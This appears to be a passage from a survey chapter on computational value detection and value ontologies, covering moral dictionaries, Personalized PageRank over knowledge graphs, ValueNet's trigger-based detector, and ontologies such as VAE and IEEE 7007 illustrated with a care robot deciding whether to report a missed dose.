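axis = (average vector of virtue words) − (average vector of vice words)
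```

The cosine between a word's vector and the axis shows which end of the axis the word is closer to, and this works even for words that no dictionary contains. A text's score is the average squared difference between its words' cosines and a baseline. Squaring removes the sign, so a text full of kindness and one full of cruelty can both score high for care.

Dictionaries are still in use, but they now have strong competition. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which presents a newer detector, finds that dictionaries scale well but handle context and implicit meaning poorly. Models trained on labelled texts handle context better but carry over poorly to new kinds of text. Prompted language models carry over better but depend on closed commercial services. The approaches can also be combined, as in a version of *MoVa* whose prompt contains dictionary words for each foundation. All of these methods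 produce a label or a score for a text. None produces statements linking a particular concept, person or event to a value such as fairness, which a knowledge graph would need.

### Mapping the dictionary by hand

Hulpus and colleagues wanted statements of that kind. They point out that texts often refer to morality through people and things that no moral dictionary would list. For example, mentioning Rebecca Reichmann Tavares, a UN diplomat who promoted race relations and human rights, suggests that an article concerns fairness. Ordinary knowledge graphs contain facts about such people but not the moral significance of those facts. They don't even record that crime is bad.

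Their method has two stages. In the first, people link each dictionary entry to matching concepts in a graph. In the second, a program uses those concepts as seeds and scores everything else in the graph by its relevance to them. They did this separately for three graphs, each of which needed its own rules for linking:

- In WordNet, the unit is a synset, a group of synonyms that share one sense. "Fair" belongs to one synset with "just" and to another for a gathering of producers to promote business. An annotator saw each candidate synset with its definition and kept it only if it was relevant to the foundation.
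- ConceptNet is a graph of everyday knowledge, with relations such as "is a", "causes" and "used for". It separates the senses of a word only by part of speech, and Hulpus and colleagues merged even those. They matched the dictionary's stems against single-word concepts and checked the matches by hand, which got rid of Churchill.
- For DBpedia, they looked for a Wikipedia article with the entry as its title and also went through Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. For "shelter", they kept the articles on buildings, animal shelters and homeless shelters, and rejected a harbour in Hong Kong along with various films and albums.

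The 324 entries became 667 seeds in WordNet, 350 in DBpedia and 3,223 in ConceptNet. ConceptNet has so many because a stem such as "care*" matches every inflected form it contains, including "careth".

### How Personalized PageRank spreads relevance

PageRank is the method that Google developed to rank web pages. It imagines someone who wanders from page to page by following links at random, and it ranks each page by how often the walker is there. In Personalized PageRank, the walker also jumps back to a chosen set of seeds from time to time. Nodes close to the seeds, or connected to them in many ways, therefore get more visits. If *S* is the set of seeds and *α* is the probability of jumping back at each step, the score *r* of a node *v* is

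```
r(v) = α · s(v) + (1 − α) · Σ r(u) · P(u → v)
```

Here *s*(*v*) is 1/|*S*| if *v* is a seed and 0 otherwise, *P*(*u* → *v*) is the probability of stepping from *u* to *v*, and the sum runs over the neighbours *u* of *v*. The scores of all the nodes add up to 1. Relations in a knowledge graph have a direction, but Hulpus and colleagues add an inverse for each one, so the walker can move along it either way.

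A graph of five concepts is enough to see how this works:

```
equality — justice — law — crime — injury
```

Suppose that "justice" is the only seed for fairness and that the walker jumps back with probability 0.2. (Hulpus and colleagues don't report the probability they used.) A concept with two neighbours passes 0.4 of its score to each, and a concept at the end of the chain passes 0.8 to its only neighbour. This gives five equations:

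```
equality = 0.4 × justice
justice  = 0.2 + 0.8 × equality + 0.4 × law
law      = 0.4 × justice + 0.4 × crime
crime    = 0.4 × law + 0.8 × injury
injury   = 0.4 × crime
```

Solving them gives the middle column below. The last column comes from a second run in which "injury" is the only seed, for harm.

| Concept | Relevance to fairness (seed: justice) | Relevance to harm (seed: injury) |
|---|---|---|
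| equality | 0.170 | 0.042 |
| justice | 0.425 | 0.105 |
| law | 0.222 | 0.178 |
| crime | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| injury | 0.052 | 0.336 |

Nobody linked law or crime to a value, but if each concept is assigned to the value with the higher score, law falls under fairness, by a small margin, and crime falls under harm.

The toy graph also shows two problems with the method. First, a concept can score highly just because it is well connected. Crime scores slightly higher for harm than injury does, even though injury is the seed, because every step from injury leads to crime and the walker also reaches crime from law. Second, the scores don't depend on what a link means. If the link between law and crime meant "forbids", crime would gain just as much relevance to fairness as if it meant "is a kind of".

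Hulpus and colleagues tried three kinds of walker. The uniform walker picks any link with equal probability. The type-uniform walker first picks a relation type and then a link of that type, so if a concept has 99 links of one type and one of another, the walker follows that single link half the time. The third also picks a type first, but is then more likely to follow links that are more exclusive, meaning that few other links of the same type start or end at the same concepts.

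### Can the graph recover the dictionary?

To test the scores, Hulpus and colleagues removed one seed at a time, reran the walk, and checked whether the removed concept still scored higher for its own class than for any other. Suppose equality had also been a seed for fairness in the toy graph. Removing it would leave justice as the only fairness seed, as in the run in the middle column. Equality scores 0.170 for fairness and 0.042 for harm in that run, so the test would count it as a success.

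They ran this test at three levels of detail. These are the results for the type-uniform walker, as shares of seeds that went back to the right class:

| Classes | Chance | WordNet | ConceptNet | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten virtues and vices | .10 | .59 | .89 | .44 |
| Five foundations and general morality | .17 | .63 | .88 | .53 |
| Virtue or vice | .50 | .83 | .97 | .74 |

The other two walkers come within .02 of these overall figures, though the choice of walker changes the results for some individual DBpedia classes by more than .10. All the results are far above chance. For the ten virtues and vices, WordNet's .59 is about as good as the best result Jing Yi Xie and colleagues obtained in 2019 in a similar test with word embeddings. Their best result for distinguishing virtue from vice was .93, well above WordNet's but below ConceptNet's.

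ConceptNet's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Its seeds include several inflected forms of the same word, so when the program removes "cares", the seeds "caring" and "cared" remain. Hulpus and colleagues tried to prevent this by ignoring the relations that link a word directly to its other forms. But two forms of a word are likely to share other neighbours too, and the walker can still get from one to the other through those. Much of the .89 may therefore come from recognising that "caring" resembles "cares", which takes no moral knowledge. Removing all the forms of a word at once would have been a harder test. Hulpus and colleagues also deleted relations such as antonymy from ConceptNet before the tests that separate virtues from vices, which would have made the two easier to separate.

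DBpedia's low score is also partly an effect of the test. Its worst class is the vice of loyalty, at .13, which has only 15 seeds. Several of these also belong to other classes, such as apostasy, which is a seed for the vices of authority and purity too. When the program removes apostasy from the loyalty seeds, the walkers for the other two classes keep jumping to it, so the program has almost no chance of assigning it to loyalty. Similarly, "segregation" is in the lists for both the virtue of loyalty and the vice of fairness, and with DBpedia the program often classifies seeds from the first class as the second.

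Apart from such cases, the mistakes are fairly understandable. In WordNet and DBpedia, a misclassified vice or virtue usually keeps its polarity but is assigned to another foundation. When the foundation is right but the polarity is wrong, it is presumably because words for a virtue and its vice appear in similar contexts.

All of these tests use words from the dictionary, but the aim was to score everything else. Hulpus and colleagues therefore list the ten highest-scoring concepts that are not seeds. WordNet's list for the virtue of fairness is good, with concepts such as "equitable", "nonpartisan" and "democratic". Its list for the vice of authority includes "resistance" and "unorthodox", but also "loyalty". In ConceptNet, "bias" and "prejudice" are among the top concepts for the virtue of fairness, and "obedience" is among the top concepts for subversion. These words are relevant to the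 foundation, but virtues are listed under the vice and vices under the virtue.

DBpedia's lists are the strangest, but they also include relevant entries that no dictionary of moral words would contain. The list for the virtue of fairness includes Coretta Scott King and Zechariah Chafee, who both stood up for civil rights, though the national debt of the United States ranks above them. The United States scores highly for several virtues and vices because so many of the seeds are articles such as "Housing segregation in the United States". This is another example of the problem with well-connected concepts. A book called *Version Control by Example* also seems to be in the top ten for subversion, under a slightly shortened title, most likely because Subversion is a program for tracking versions of code. If so, the graph reintroduced the ambiguity that Hulpus and colleagues set out to remove.

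Kobbe later applied the WordNet scores to real text, using a program that works out the sense of each word, looks up the scores of those senses and averages them. On tweets, this did a little better than counting dictionary words. On arguments from debate sites, it did worse than random guessing, so interpreting text is evidently much harder than recovering a dictionary.

### QUOKKA, from a seed word to a list of triggers

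ValueNet also starts with words, but it uses frames to get from one word to the next. *That's All Folks* (De Giorgis and Gangemi, 2023) describes this procedure, called QUOKKA, and applies it to a module of folk values, which are things that people call values in everyday life but that the main theories leave out, such as punctuality, fitness and wealth. De Giorgis and Gangemi collected more than 350 candidates from lists on the web and merged duplicates such as "winning" and "victory", leaving more than 300.

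One of them is risk. The lists describe people who value risk as willing to follow their gut and face failure for the chance of a big payoff. The procedure sends a series of SPARQL queries to Framester, and the results of one query become the input of another:

| Step | Results for "risk" | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a seed word | "risk" | A person |
| Find the frames that any sense of the word evokes | RiskySituation, RunRisk, BeingAtRisk, Daring, Endangering | The program finds them and a person selects |
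| Find the word senses that evoke the selected frames | Senses of the verbs "risk", "gamble" and "venture" in WordNet | The program |
| Find the matching verbs | Risk, Gamble and Venture in VerbNet | The program |
| Find related concepts in ConceptNet, starting from the seed word | Concepts linked by relations such as "is a", "causes" and "used for" | The program |
| Follow those concepts to encyclopedias and dictionaries | The entries for risk in DBpedia and Wikidata, and words such as "risky" in Wiktionary | The program |

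Further queries add entries from YAGO, another large store of facts, that are identical to the WordNet senses. They also add anything that Framester records as a close match to one of the selected frames. Other queries look for roles within frames and for semantic types, but the semantic type results mean little until an expert has filtered them. De Giorgis and Gangemi add that checking the automatic steps by hand could improve the data, since Framester is so large.

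In *Framester*, Gangemi, Alam and colleagues connect FrameNet to other resources, partly because FrameNet covers too little on its own. The wider coverage helps with words such as "gamble", which a stem such as "risk*" would never find. Both "gamble" and "risk" evoke a frame that someone selected.

De Giorgis and Gangemi's procedure rests on the explicit assumption that if a word evokes a frame and the frame triggers a value, the word also triggers the value to some extent. But a frame can be about the right subject without involving the value. The frame BeingAtRisk perfectly fits someone whose home is at risk from flooding, but that person probably doesn't value risk, as a gambler may well do. Choosing the frames is therefore the most important decision in the procedure, because each frame that a person accepts brings in all the words that evoke it. In the finished graph, the adjective "dangerous"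 triggers risk, which makes sense if the value is about danger but not if it is about a taste for danger.

The two methods also rely on different human judgments. Hulpus and colleagues had annotators judge hundreds of individual word senses and computed the rest. De Giorgis and Gangemi have someone judge a handful of frames for each value. This takes much less work, which is why they could cover over 300 values where Hulpus and colleagues covered five foundations, but one bad judgment causes more errors.

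### From a sentence to its values

A program can use a graph of triggers to look for those triggers in text, but it needs a parser that turns sentences into graphs. ValueNet's builders use FRED, which combines statistical methods with rules. FRED identifies word senses, the frames a sentence evokes and who fills which role, then writes the result in RDF. De Giorgis and colleagues describe three steps for the sentence "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship."

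**Step 1: from text to graph.** With shortened names and most of the detail left out, the graph is something like this:

```
organize_1     agent             we
organize_1     theme             protest_1
protest_1      type              Protest
protest_1      against           dictatorship_1
dictatorship_1 type              Dictatorship
Protest        equivalentClass   protest-noun-1
Dictatorship   equivalentClass   dictatorship-noun-1
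```

The last two lines connect the sentence to WordNet, where "protest-noun-1" is the first sense of the noun.

**Step 2: from graph to query.** The program takes every subject, relation and object in the graph and asks whether ValueNet has it as a trigger. For the protest, the query is:

```
SELECT ?value
WHERE { :protest-noun-1 :triggers ?value }
```

**Step 3: adding what the query finds.** Each match becomes a new fact in the sentence's own graph:

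```
protest-noun-1        triggers   Subversion
dictatorship-noun-1   triggers   Oppression
```

The enriched graph shows which part of the sentence evokes which value. If no query finds anything, the detector labels the sentence "non-moral".

The detector can look up only triggers that are in FRED's graph, and FRED doesn't always produce a graph. When De Giorgis and Gangemi gave it 1,000 entries from a collection of Reddit comments, it failed on 56, and they suspect that slang, abbreviations such as "imho" and irregular syntax were the cause. *Uncovering Values* (Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2022) reports that even when FRED produces a graph, it may leave out the sense or frame of a word in a subordinate clause because its rules treat the word as less important.

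FRED can also pick the wrong sense of a word. Gangemi, Graciotti and colleagues (2026), in *Text2AMR2FRED, converting text into RDF/OWL knowledge graphs via abstract meaning representation*, compared its output for 41 sentences with that of a successor, which parses each sentence with a neural network and uses rules to convert the result to RDF. An expert judged 78% of FRED's facts to be correct, compared with 95% of the successor's. The gap was widest for equivalences between classes, where 61% of FRED's facts were correct, compared with 99% of the successor's. Facts of this kind link a word such as "protest" to its sense in WordNet, so the detector's lookups have often started from the wrong entry, however carefully people chose the triggers. Replacing the parser would fix many of these errors without changing the triggers, although the comparison did not include value detection.

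Some of ValueNet's builders have also tried moral classification without the graph. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues propose using large language models with no training on labelled examples, because models trained for the task tend to fit one set of texts too closely and do worse on others.

### Degrees of relevance or a list of triggers?

Personalized PageRank gives every concept that the walker can reach from the seeds a score for each value, even if the score is tiny, whereas in ValueNet a concept either is a trigger for a value or isn't. Scores are useful for ranking, such as finding which of ten headlines is most closely related to fairness. They are less suitable for deciding whether a headline is about fairness at all, because someone has to choose a cutoff, and a sensible cutoff for one value may be wrong for another whose seeds lie in a denser part of the graph.

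ValueNet requires no cutoff, but it counts all triggers equally, so a word that is central to a value counts as much as one that came in through a loose match to a frame. Asprino and colleagues suggest that later versions could count how many triggers a sentence has for each value and give some kinds of trigger more weight than others. Another option would be to combine the methods by running Personalized PageRank from the frames that people selected and using the scores as weights.

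However, the scores would make the results harder to dispute. A critic can remove a trigger by deleting one fact, but the national debt's fairness score is a sum over so many paths through DBpedia that deleting any one link would hardly change it.

Both methods are meant to solve the dictionary's problem with ambiguous words, but they only partly do. The WordNet version of each can distinguish a fair trial from a funfair if another program has identified the right sense in the text. ConceptNet, which did best in the leave-one-out test, can't make this distinction because it has only one node for "fair". Some of the relevance that the walker brings to that node therefore passes to whatever ConceptNet contains about funfairs.

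#### Negation

Kobbe gives the example "I could never hurt you." The word "hurt" belongs to harm, but the sentence expresses something closer to care. Since even human annotators would find it hard to choose, Kobbe merged each virtue with its vice into a single category, so the sentence counts as Care/Harm either way. This is a reasonable way to identify what a text is about, but it doesn't show whether the text expresses the virtue or the vice. A program that averages the scores of word senses couldn't tell the difference anyway, because it has already dropped the word "never".

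ValueNet's detector could take negation into account, because FRED marks a negated event in the graph with the truth value "false". In the comparison with its successor, FRED did this correctly in nearly all cases, though there were very few of them. But the detector that Asprino and colleagues tested doesn't use the mark, so "We did not betray him" triggers Betrayal, just as "We betrayed him" does. They propose a future rule under which negating a violation could express commitment to the opposite value.

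That rule would work for "I could never hurt you" and "We did not betray him". It would work less well for "The storm did not hurt anyone", which describes good luck rather than kindness. Applying the rule in reverse would also be risky, since someone who is not loyal to a football club has not betrayed it. The rule would have to include who or what did, or didn't do, the action, and the roles in FRED's graph could supply some of that information.

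#### Mentioning a value and endorsing it

A text can also contain a moral word without taking a moral position. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of passages in which people moralise, therefore uses a word list only to retrieve candidate passages automatically. Annotators then decide which of them are moralising. Their guidelines require more than a moral word, so they look for the values in a passage, the demand someone is making and the people involved. By this standard, "Anyone loyal to this town should vote for the bridge" is a moralisation, but "The exhibition has a section on loyalty oaths" is not.

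Neither graph method has a second stage of this kind. A relevance score measures how close a concept is to a value, and people who oppose a value have to use much the same concepts as people who defend it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* reports something similar for the second version of the dictionary, where the vice words for care, such as "harm" and "injured", did not correlate significantly with the care foundation.

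In ValueNet, the protest sentence would keep both of its triggers, Subversion and Oppression, if it were changed to "We are banning a protest against dictatorship". The word "banning" might add other triggers, but those two would remain even though the speaker now opposes the protest. FRED's graph records who is doing what to the protest, which would distinguish the two sentences, and ValueCore can express the difference through its recognitions, appraisals and commitments. But the detector only adds triggers, so a historian's description of such a protest and an activist's call for one produce the same two.

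## What can an agent do with a value ontology?

A detector only has to label the protest sentence, but an agent, such as a robot or a program that acts on someone's behalf, has to choose between options. It therefore needs a record of the options, which rules apply to them, how each option would affect each value, and whose judgement that is.

The web identifiers of ValueNet's Schwartz and Moral Foundations modules belong to SPICE, a European project on museums and their visitors. For the Pietro Micca scenario, a museum could use these modules in a program that stores one visitor's pride in Micca and another's objection to the sacrifice, then shows each visitor the other's view. ValueCore's recognitions, appraisals and commitments are enough for this because the museum never has to decide which visitor is right, whereas a robot with two incompatible duties has to choose one.

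### The value-awareness ontology

Value awareness engineering is a research field that tries to build agents that can tell which outcomes fit a set of values and behave accordingly. Its researchers mean different things by words such as "norm" and "alignment". To give them a common vocabulary, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, built the VAE ontology in OWL. It has 129 classes, many of them imported from DOLCE Ultralight, and these are the main ones:

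- Values, which come from ValueNet, including all the values in its Schwartz module.
- Agents, which may be people or programs.
- Norms, which are rules for agents. Some of the vocabulary for these comes from ODRL, a web standard for stating permissions and other rights of use.
- Outcomes, which are events.
- Contexts, which are situations in DOLCE's sense.
- Statements, which are descriptions in DOLCE's sense.

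The ontology records the claim that a norm promotes a value as an agent's statement, made in some context and based on some property of the norm, rather than as a fact. Two agents can therefore make opposite statements without causing a contradiction. Preferences between values are also statements. Each compares two values, with one relation pointing to the superior value and another to the inferior one.

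Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote seven competency questions for the ontology. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Competency question | Example from a care home |
|---|---|
| How is a value-related concept defined in a context, and where does it belong in its theory? | Personal security belongs to conservation |
| How do norms affect agents? | Caregivers have a duty to report missed doses |
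| What types of outcome are there, and which agents take part? | A missed dose involves a patient and a robot |
| Which properties of an outcome or norm relate to a value, and in which context? | The number of people who see a medical record relates to privacy |
| What can an agent state about how well outcomes or norms fit values, and from which properties? | A nurse states that reporting promotes security because patients miss fewer doses |
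| Which agents are stated to be value-aware, given how they behave? | A manager states that the robot is value-aware because it asks before sharing data |
| What arguments does an agent give for its statements? | The nurse cites last year's hospital admissions |

None of the seven questions asks what an agent should do.

The ontology also has to accommodate two views of what values apply to. On a consequentialist view, an agent judges an action by the states it leads to, so telling a nurse about a missed dose is fine if everyone ends up better off. On a deontological view, actions and norms relate to values independently of their outcomes, so telling the nurse may violate privacy even if no harm comes of it. The VAE ontology can represent both views because a statement can be about either a norm or an outcome.

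### Three theories in one vocabulary

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the vocabulary by encoding three existing theories in it. Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra (2022) search for the norm settings, such as a tax rate, that lead a group of agents to the states that best fit a set of values. Nardine Osman and Mark d'Inverno (2023) arrange values in a taxonomy that starts with general concepts and ends with properties a program can measure. In a care home, the measurable property for privacy might be the number of records shared without consent. Marc Serramia and colleagues (2018) choose a set of norms that supports the preferred values as much as possible within a budget. In this theory, two norms can be incompatible or interchangeable, or one can generalise the other, as "report every missed dose" generalises "report missed doses of insulin".

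| Theory | Concepts encoded | Axioms used | Axioms per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra | 8 | 800 | 100 |
| Osman and d'Inverno | 14 | 734 | 52 |
| Serramia and colleagues | 27 | 671 | 25 |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the falling ratio as a sign that the encodings became more concise as the theories became more complex, but the ratio falls mainly because the third theory has over three times as many concepts as the first. The number of axioms fell by only 16%, and most of the first theory's axioms describe technical details of its running example. A consequentialist theory and a deontological one both fitted into the vocabulary without logical inconsistencies, which is better evidence for it.

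The parts of the three theories that didn't fit in OWL were mostly arithmetic. All three compute scores, and OWL could not always aggregate the numbers, even with SWRL, a language for adding if-then rules.

The other difficulty was that OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown rather than false. If an editor records no conflict between two norms, a reasoner can't infer that there is none, so it couldn't work out which of Serramia's sets of norms are free of conflict.

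Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues checked the ontology with a reasoner and a program that scans for common design mistakes. They left testing it in a simulated or deployed system for later. The project's web page, *VAE ontology*, lists the three theories the ontology encodes but no applications.

### An industry standard for robots

IEEE, the engineers' association that also sets technical standards, published IEEE 7007, an ontology for robots, in November 2021. IEEE (2021) describes it as a guideline for developers or a reference taxonomy that helps roboticists, ethicists and others communicate precisely. Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, explain its five parts, which cover general concepts, norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations.

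IEEE 7007 is built around plans, whereas the VAE ontology is built around statements about values. An agent perceives a situation and selects a plan from a repertoire that an ethical theory may restrict. The plan's actions should then satisfy the norms the theory prescribes. The agent can be simple. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that stops whenever it detects movement in its working area. The robot does no moral reasoning, but its programmers have in effect chosen an ethical theory for it.

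Several of the standard's concepts suit a care robot well:

- An agent role gives whoever fills it certain capabilities, rights and obligations. An agent in the role of Caregiver is responsible for representing and protecting the person who depends on it.
- An action rationale records the justification for an action. The example in the article is a home care agent that accepts an elderly person's refusal to take medicine on time, with the principle of autonomy as its rationale.
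- Personal data is any information artefact about a person, with health data as a subcategory. A relation called "consents to" links the person, the data and the process that uses it.
- An ethical dilemma is a case where norms attached to an action conflict, or where no choice is clearly acceptable.

Houghtaling and colleagues say the standard aims to represent whether an agent follows an ethical theory, whichever theory that is. It does not define what counts as ethical behaviour in a given context. Its axioms are written in the Common Logic Interchange Format rather than OWL and are not tied to any technology. A robot maker therefore has to extend the ontology for its own application and translate the result before a robot can use it. The standard includes four example use cases, which the working group used to analyse the domain. Houghtaling and colleagues expect industry to adopt the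 standard.

The Ethics Ontology, by Michael DeBellis, starts from the everyday notion of a value. Lazzari and colleagues say it explores that notion to some extent but object that it isn't grounded in any specific theory. An agent that needed Schwartz's account of which values conflict would have to get it elsewhere, such as from ValueNet, as the VAE ontology does.

### A missed dose

Suppose that a care robot brings a patient some tablets every morning. Today the patient has left them untouched and asked the robot not to tell anyone. The robot can report the missed dose to a nurse or keep quiet. Using ideas from both IEEE 7007 and the VAE ontology, with simplified names, an editor might enter these facts:

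```
robot_1     caregiverOf     patient_1
record_1    type            MissedDoseRecord
record_1    about           patient_1
report_1    discloses       record_1
quiet_1     withholds       record_1
report_1    alternativeTo   quiet_1
patient_1   refuses         report_1
report_1    promotes        Security–personal
quiet_1     promotes        Self-direction–action
```

The editor also needs some axioms and rules, given here partly in plain words:

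```
MissedDoseRecord SubClassOf HealthData
HealthData       SubClassOf PersonalData

Rule 1   IF   an agent is the caregiver of a person
         AND  an option withholds a missed-dose record about that person
         THEN the option breaches the duty to protect

Rule 2   IF   an option discloses personal data about a person
         AND  that person refuses the option
         THEN the option breaches the duty of confidentiality

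Rule 3   IF   two options are alternatives
         AND  each of them breaches a duty
         THEN the choice between them is an ethical dilemma
```

A reasoner can now derive several things that nobody entered:

1. The record is health data and therefore personal data.
2. Keeping quiet breaches the duty to protect, by rule 1.
3. Reporting breaches the duty of confidentiality, by rule 2 and step 1.
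4. The choice is an ethical dilemma, by rule 3.
5. Reporting promotes a value in conservation, and keeping quiet promotes one in openness to change. ValueNet's axioms oppose these two groups.

To choose, the robot needs to know which value matters more, so its program looks for a comparison:

```
SELECT ?higher
WHERE { ?comparison  :hasSuperior  ?higher .
        ?comparison  :hasInferior  ?lower }
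```

The query returns nothing because no fact or axiom ranks security above self-direction or the other way round. The reasoner can't infer a ranking from the conflict between them, because opposition is symmetric. The empty result doesn't mean that the two values are equally important.

Even step 5 depends on how the editor classified the options. Reporting a missed dose could just as well promote caring, which is in self-transcendence. That group is next to openness to change on Schwartz's circle, and the axioms do not oppose the two, so step 5 would disappear, although the patient and the nurse would disagree as much as before. Schwartz's list also has no value called privacy, so the editor put the patient's wish under self-direction. But someone who wants to keep a medical condition secret may be worried about safety, in which case both options would promote personal security.

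#### Adding a ranking

The editor could ask the patient, record a comparison that ranks self-direction above security, and add a rule to prefer the option that promotes the higher-ranked value. The reasoner would then infer that the robot should keep quiet, whether the patient had skipped a vitamin tablet or a drug that prevents strokes. This is because the comparison ranks the two values but doesn't record how much of each is at stake. The VAE ontology lets an editor tie a comparison to a context, so "skipped a vital drug" could have its own ranking, but someone would have to foresee every such context.

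A nurse might record the opposite comparison. The ontology could hold both as statements by different agents, but the robot would still need a rule about whose statement to follow. The action rationale in IEEE 7007 doesn't provide that rule, since the robot could record either autonomy as its reason for keeping quiet or protection as its reason for reporting.

#### What if the patient says nothing?

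Rule 2 applies only because the patient explicitly refused. If the patient had said nothing, a care home might want the robot to treat the lack of consent as a reason not to share the record. An OWL reasoner can't do that, because it doesn't infer from a missing record of consent that the patient never consented. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest adding SHACL, a web standard for checking data against constraints, which can treat missing information as a failure. This would help with missing consent, but not with ranking the two values.

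### Finding out what an action promotes

The last two facts in the example state which value each option promotes. Researchers call a set of such facts a value promotion scheme, and designers usually write it in advance. De la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski (2026) point out in *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* that a fixed scheme fails when the context changes which values an action promotes. For example, reporting a missed dose might not promote the patient's security if an abusive relative can read the record.

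One alternative is to derive the scheme from descriptions of the actions. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) cites a 2025 chapter by Sara García-Rodríguez, Marcelo Karanik and Alicia Pina-Zapata as an example of extracting promotion schemes from text for use in other systems. *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a full agent of this kind. The agent receives a written description of each option. The language model BERT, with an extra layer trained on labelled text, estimates how much the option promotes or demotes each of Schwartz's 19 values. A separate component combines these estimates with the importance the agent attaches to each value.

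That component uses Schwartz's circle, but as arithmetic instead of axioms. The weight of two values together is

```
w(a, b) = w(a) + w(b) + c · w(a) · w(b)
```

where *c* is −0.25 if the values are in the same higher-order group, 0 if their groups are adjacent and +0.25 if their groups are opposite. Take an agent that gives one value a weight of 0.8 and another 0.6. If they are power and achievement, which are in the same group, their joint weight is 1.28. If they are power and universalism, it is 1.52. (The program later rescales the weights.) The reasoning is that someone who values power will probably value achievement too, so counting both in full would exaggerate their importance, whereas it is unusual to care about both power and universalism.

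Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez tested the agent in a simulated British election. It read a summary of the Labour Party's ideology and one of the Conservative Party's, and voted for the party that fitted its values better:

| Agent | Alignment with Labour | Alignment with the Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voter | 0.0727 | 0.0265 |
| Right-wing voter | 0.0636 | 0.0924 |

They then made 200 slightly varied copies of these two agents, and 98% of the copies voted the same way as their original. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they had set the left-wing agent's values from studies of how real voters' values relate to party choice, and assumed the opposite for the right-wing agent. The result suggests that the components work together, but not that the agent would make good decisions on less familiar questions.

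The simulation also had a flaw in its value detector, which identified some values that the Conservative text demoted but none that the Labour text demoted. As a result, agents without strong political leanings tended to vote Labour, even though the weighing component worked as designed.

De la Cruz and colleagues replace BERT with a sequence of large language models. The first reads academic texts about a theory of values and writes a specification of each value, with a description, tags and examples. An expert can correct these specifications. The second model finds the values in a text, and the third rates how strongly the text supports or resists each one and gives a reason. They tried this on a passage by someone who had given up climbing the corporate ladder for personal fulfilment. The passage was rated as mildly resisting achievement and strongly supporting self-direction. *Value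 Lens*, by de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski (2025), describes an earlier version that also aimed to establish which values an action promotes or undermines.

With either design, the results depend heavily on who writes the descriptions. "Tell the nurse so that the patient gets help" and "pass on the patient's medical information against her wishes" describe the same act, but a detector would probably find different values in them. A designer who writes the descriptions is therefore choosing which values to associate with the act, though less visibly than one who writes the promotion scheme by hand.

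### Leaving the weighing to another component

One could reply that an ontology doesn't have to rank values to be useful, since another component can do that. Suppose that a detector finds that reporting the missed dose promotes security by 0.6 and demotes self-direction by 0.5, and that keeping quiet does the reverse. The method used by Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez then reduces to this:

```
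alignment(report) = 0.6 × w(security) − 0.5 × w(self-direction)
alignment(quiet)  = 0.5 × w(self-direction) − 0.6 × w(security)
```

If security has a weight of 0.7 and self-direction a weight of 0.6, reporting scores 0.12 and keeping quiet scores −0.12, so the robot reports. If the weight of self-direction rises to 0.9, reporting scores −0.03 and the robot keeps quiet. The program can store the result in the ontology as a statement, along with the weights and a record of who set them.

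The components share the ontology's identifiers, so when a nurse changes the weight of personal security, the change applies to the same value the detector measures. The care home could also replace the detector or the weighing method without changing the rest.

But a plain list of names with definitions would be enough for much of this. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez's agents use Schwartz's 19 values without querying an ontology, as does the system that de la Cruz and colleagues built around their specifications. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) steered a language model's replies with even less, by putting the name of one value in the prompt.

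In the care example, the axioms and rules add step 4, the inference that the choice is a dilemma. A robot could use this as a signal to stop and ask someone, which is often better than acting on a small difference between two uncertain scores. It would have to choose carefully whom to ask, because asking the nurse whether to report the missed dose would reveal it. The robot could go back to the patient, explain the risk and ask again, but the reasoner couldn't have produced this third option because nobody had entered it.

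The signal would also come too often. Rule 3 applies however minor the breaches are, and in a care home almost any choice goes slightly against somebody's wishes or some duty. The robot would need a threshold for how serious a dilemma must be before it asks for help, and setting that threshold means weighing the values after all.

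## Whose values does a value graph record?

In the care home, an editor could store both the patient's ranking of values and the nurse's, because each ranking was attributed to a person. ValueNet's triggers aren't attributed to anyone, so the graph presents "Protest triggers Subversion" as a fact to police chiefs and protesters alike.

Ruskov, Dagioglou and colleagues (2023), in *A Knowledge Graph of Values across Space and Time*, object to this approach. They attribute an "absolutist epistemology" to formal models such as ValueNet, meaning that the builders treat knowledge as settled for everyone and aim only to represent it. They find this too restrictive for the humanities, where scholars expect a play or painting to mean different things in different periods. They start instead from social constructivism, the view that knowledge comes from shared interpretation and so belongs to a particular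 society and time.

The objection is only partly fair to ValueNet. Every recognition, appraisal and commitment in ValueCore involves an agent, so the ontology can represent the two gallery visitors' disagreement about Pietro Micca. De Giorgis and colleagues describe it as an attempt to formalise different perspectives. But someone has to enter each visitor's view by hand, while the detector uses the same triggers for everyone. Ruskov and colleagues also write that ValueNet's builders did not fill a knowledge graph. This overlooks the triggers for the moral foundations, the part of ValueNet that best fits their criticism.

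### Did Schwartz fix the list in advance?

De Giorgis and Gangemi repeat an older criticism that Schwartz decided the number and arrangement of values before testing them. A questionnaire that covers only the values on a list can't reveal one that is missing from it.

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, replies that the list of ten values follows from what people and groups need. Conformity, for example, is on it because people can't interact smoothly or keep a group together unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others. He also describes a test in which researchers in 18 countries added items that mattered in their own culture and that they thought the survey might lack. They assigned each item in advance to one of the ten values. The new items correlated as expected with the established ones, and no eleventh value emerged.

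This is decent evidence, but the test would have missed some gaps. A new value would stand out only if several of the added items clustered together, separate from the rest. A single item for a purely local value could easily be mistaken for a slightly poor measure of the nearest value on the circle. Schwartz concedes that the completeness of any such list "cannot be tested definitively".

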